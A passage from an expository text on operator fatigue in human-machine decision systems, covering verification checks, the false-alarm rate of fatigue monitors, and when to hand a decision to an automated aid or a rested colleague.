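A better rule might require the operator to enter what a reading shows. Software could then compare the entry with the sensor data and catch cases of "looking but not seeing". But software programmed with the readings that would contradict a diagnosis could also flag the contradiction itself, which would be less work for a tired operator.

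If the system requires a check only before an operator accepts a recommendation, tired operators may reject correct recommendations to skip the check. Requiring a check before accepting or rejecting avoids this problem but takes more time.

### Responding to signs of fatigue

In principle, a system could monitor the operator and change the display, require more checks or hand over the task when it detects fatigue. Like an alarm for rare threats, such a monitor could raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose an operator is seriously impaired in 5% of ten-minute periods, and the monitor detects 80% of those periods but also raises an alarm in 10% of the others. In 1,000 periods, it will raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of its alarms will be right. If false alarms keep taking control of equipment away from a crew, the crew will soon want to switch the monitor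 off.

Detecting sleepiness also does not show whether an operator is judging recommendations badly. In the Berlin and Navy experiments, a monitor that responded only to sleepiness might have taken over from people who were doing the job well. Tracking how operators check recommendations would be more relevant, because software could prompt those who start to open fewer readings, as the Berlin students who followed the wrong diagnosis by day had done.

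Changing the display during a watch also takes up the operator's time, because they have to notice the change and recall what the new symbols mean. Giving the machine more of the work can also slow the operator's reactions, as in the driving-simulator experiment that Matthews describes.

Handing the decision over to the machine makes sense only if the machine alone is more accurate than the operator and the machine together. By the earlier calculation, an operator with a d′ of 1 adds almost nothing to an aid that is right 90% of the time, so handing over would lose little accuracy. But that holds only while the aid stays that accurate. In unfamiliar conditions it may not, and a handover removes the person who might have noticed that something was wrong.

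A rested colleague could take over instead, but would need time to learn the situation. A monitor could trigger the handover at as bad a moment as the change of watch on the Gettysburg. Forecasts based on sleep history are less precise about the individual, but they would let a commander arrange relief before the watch begins, when the operators still have time to brief each other.
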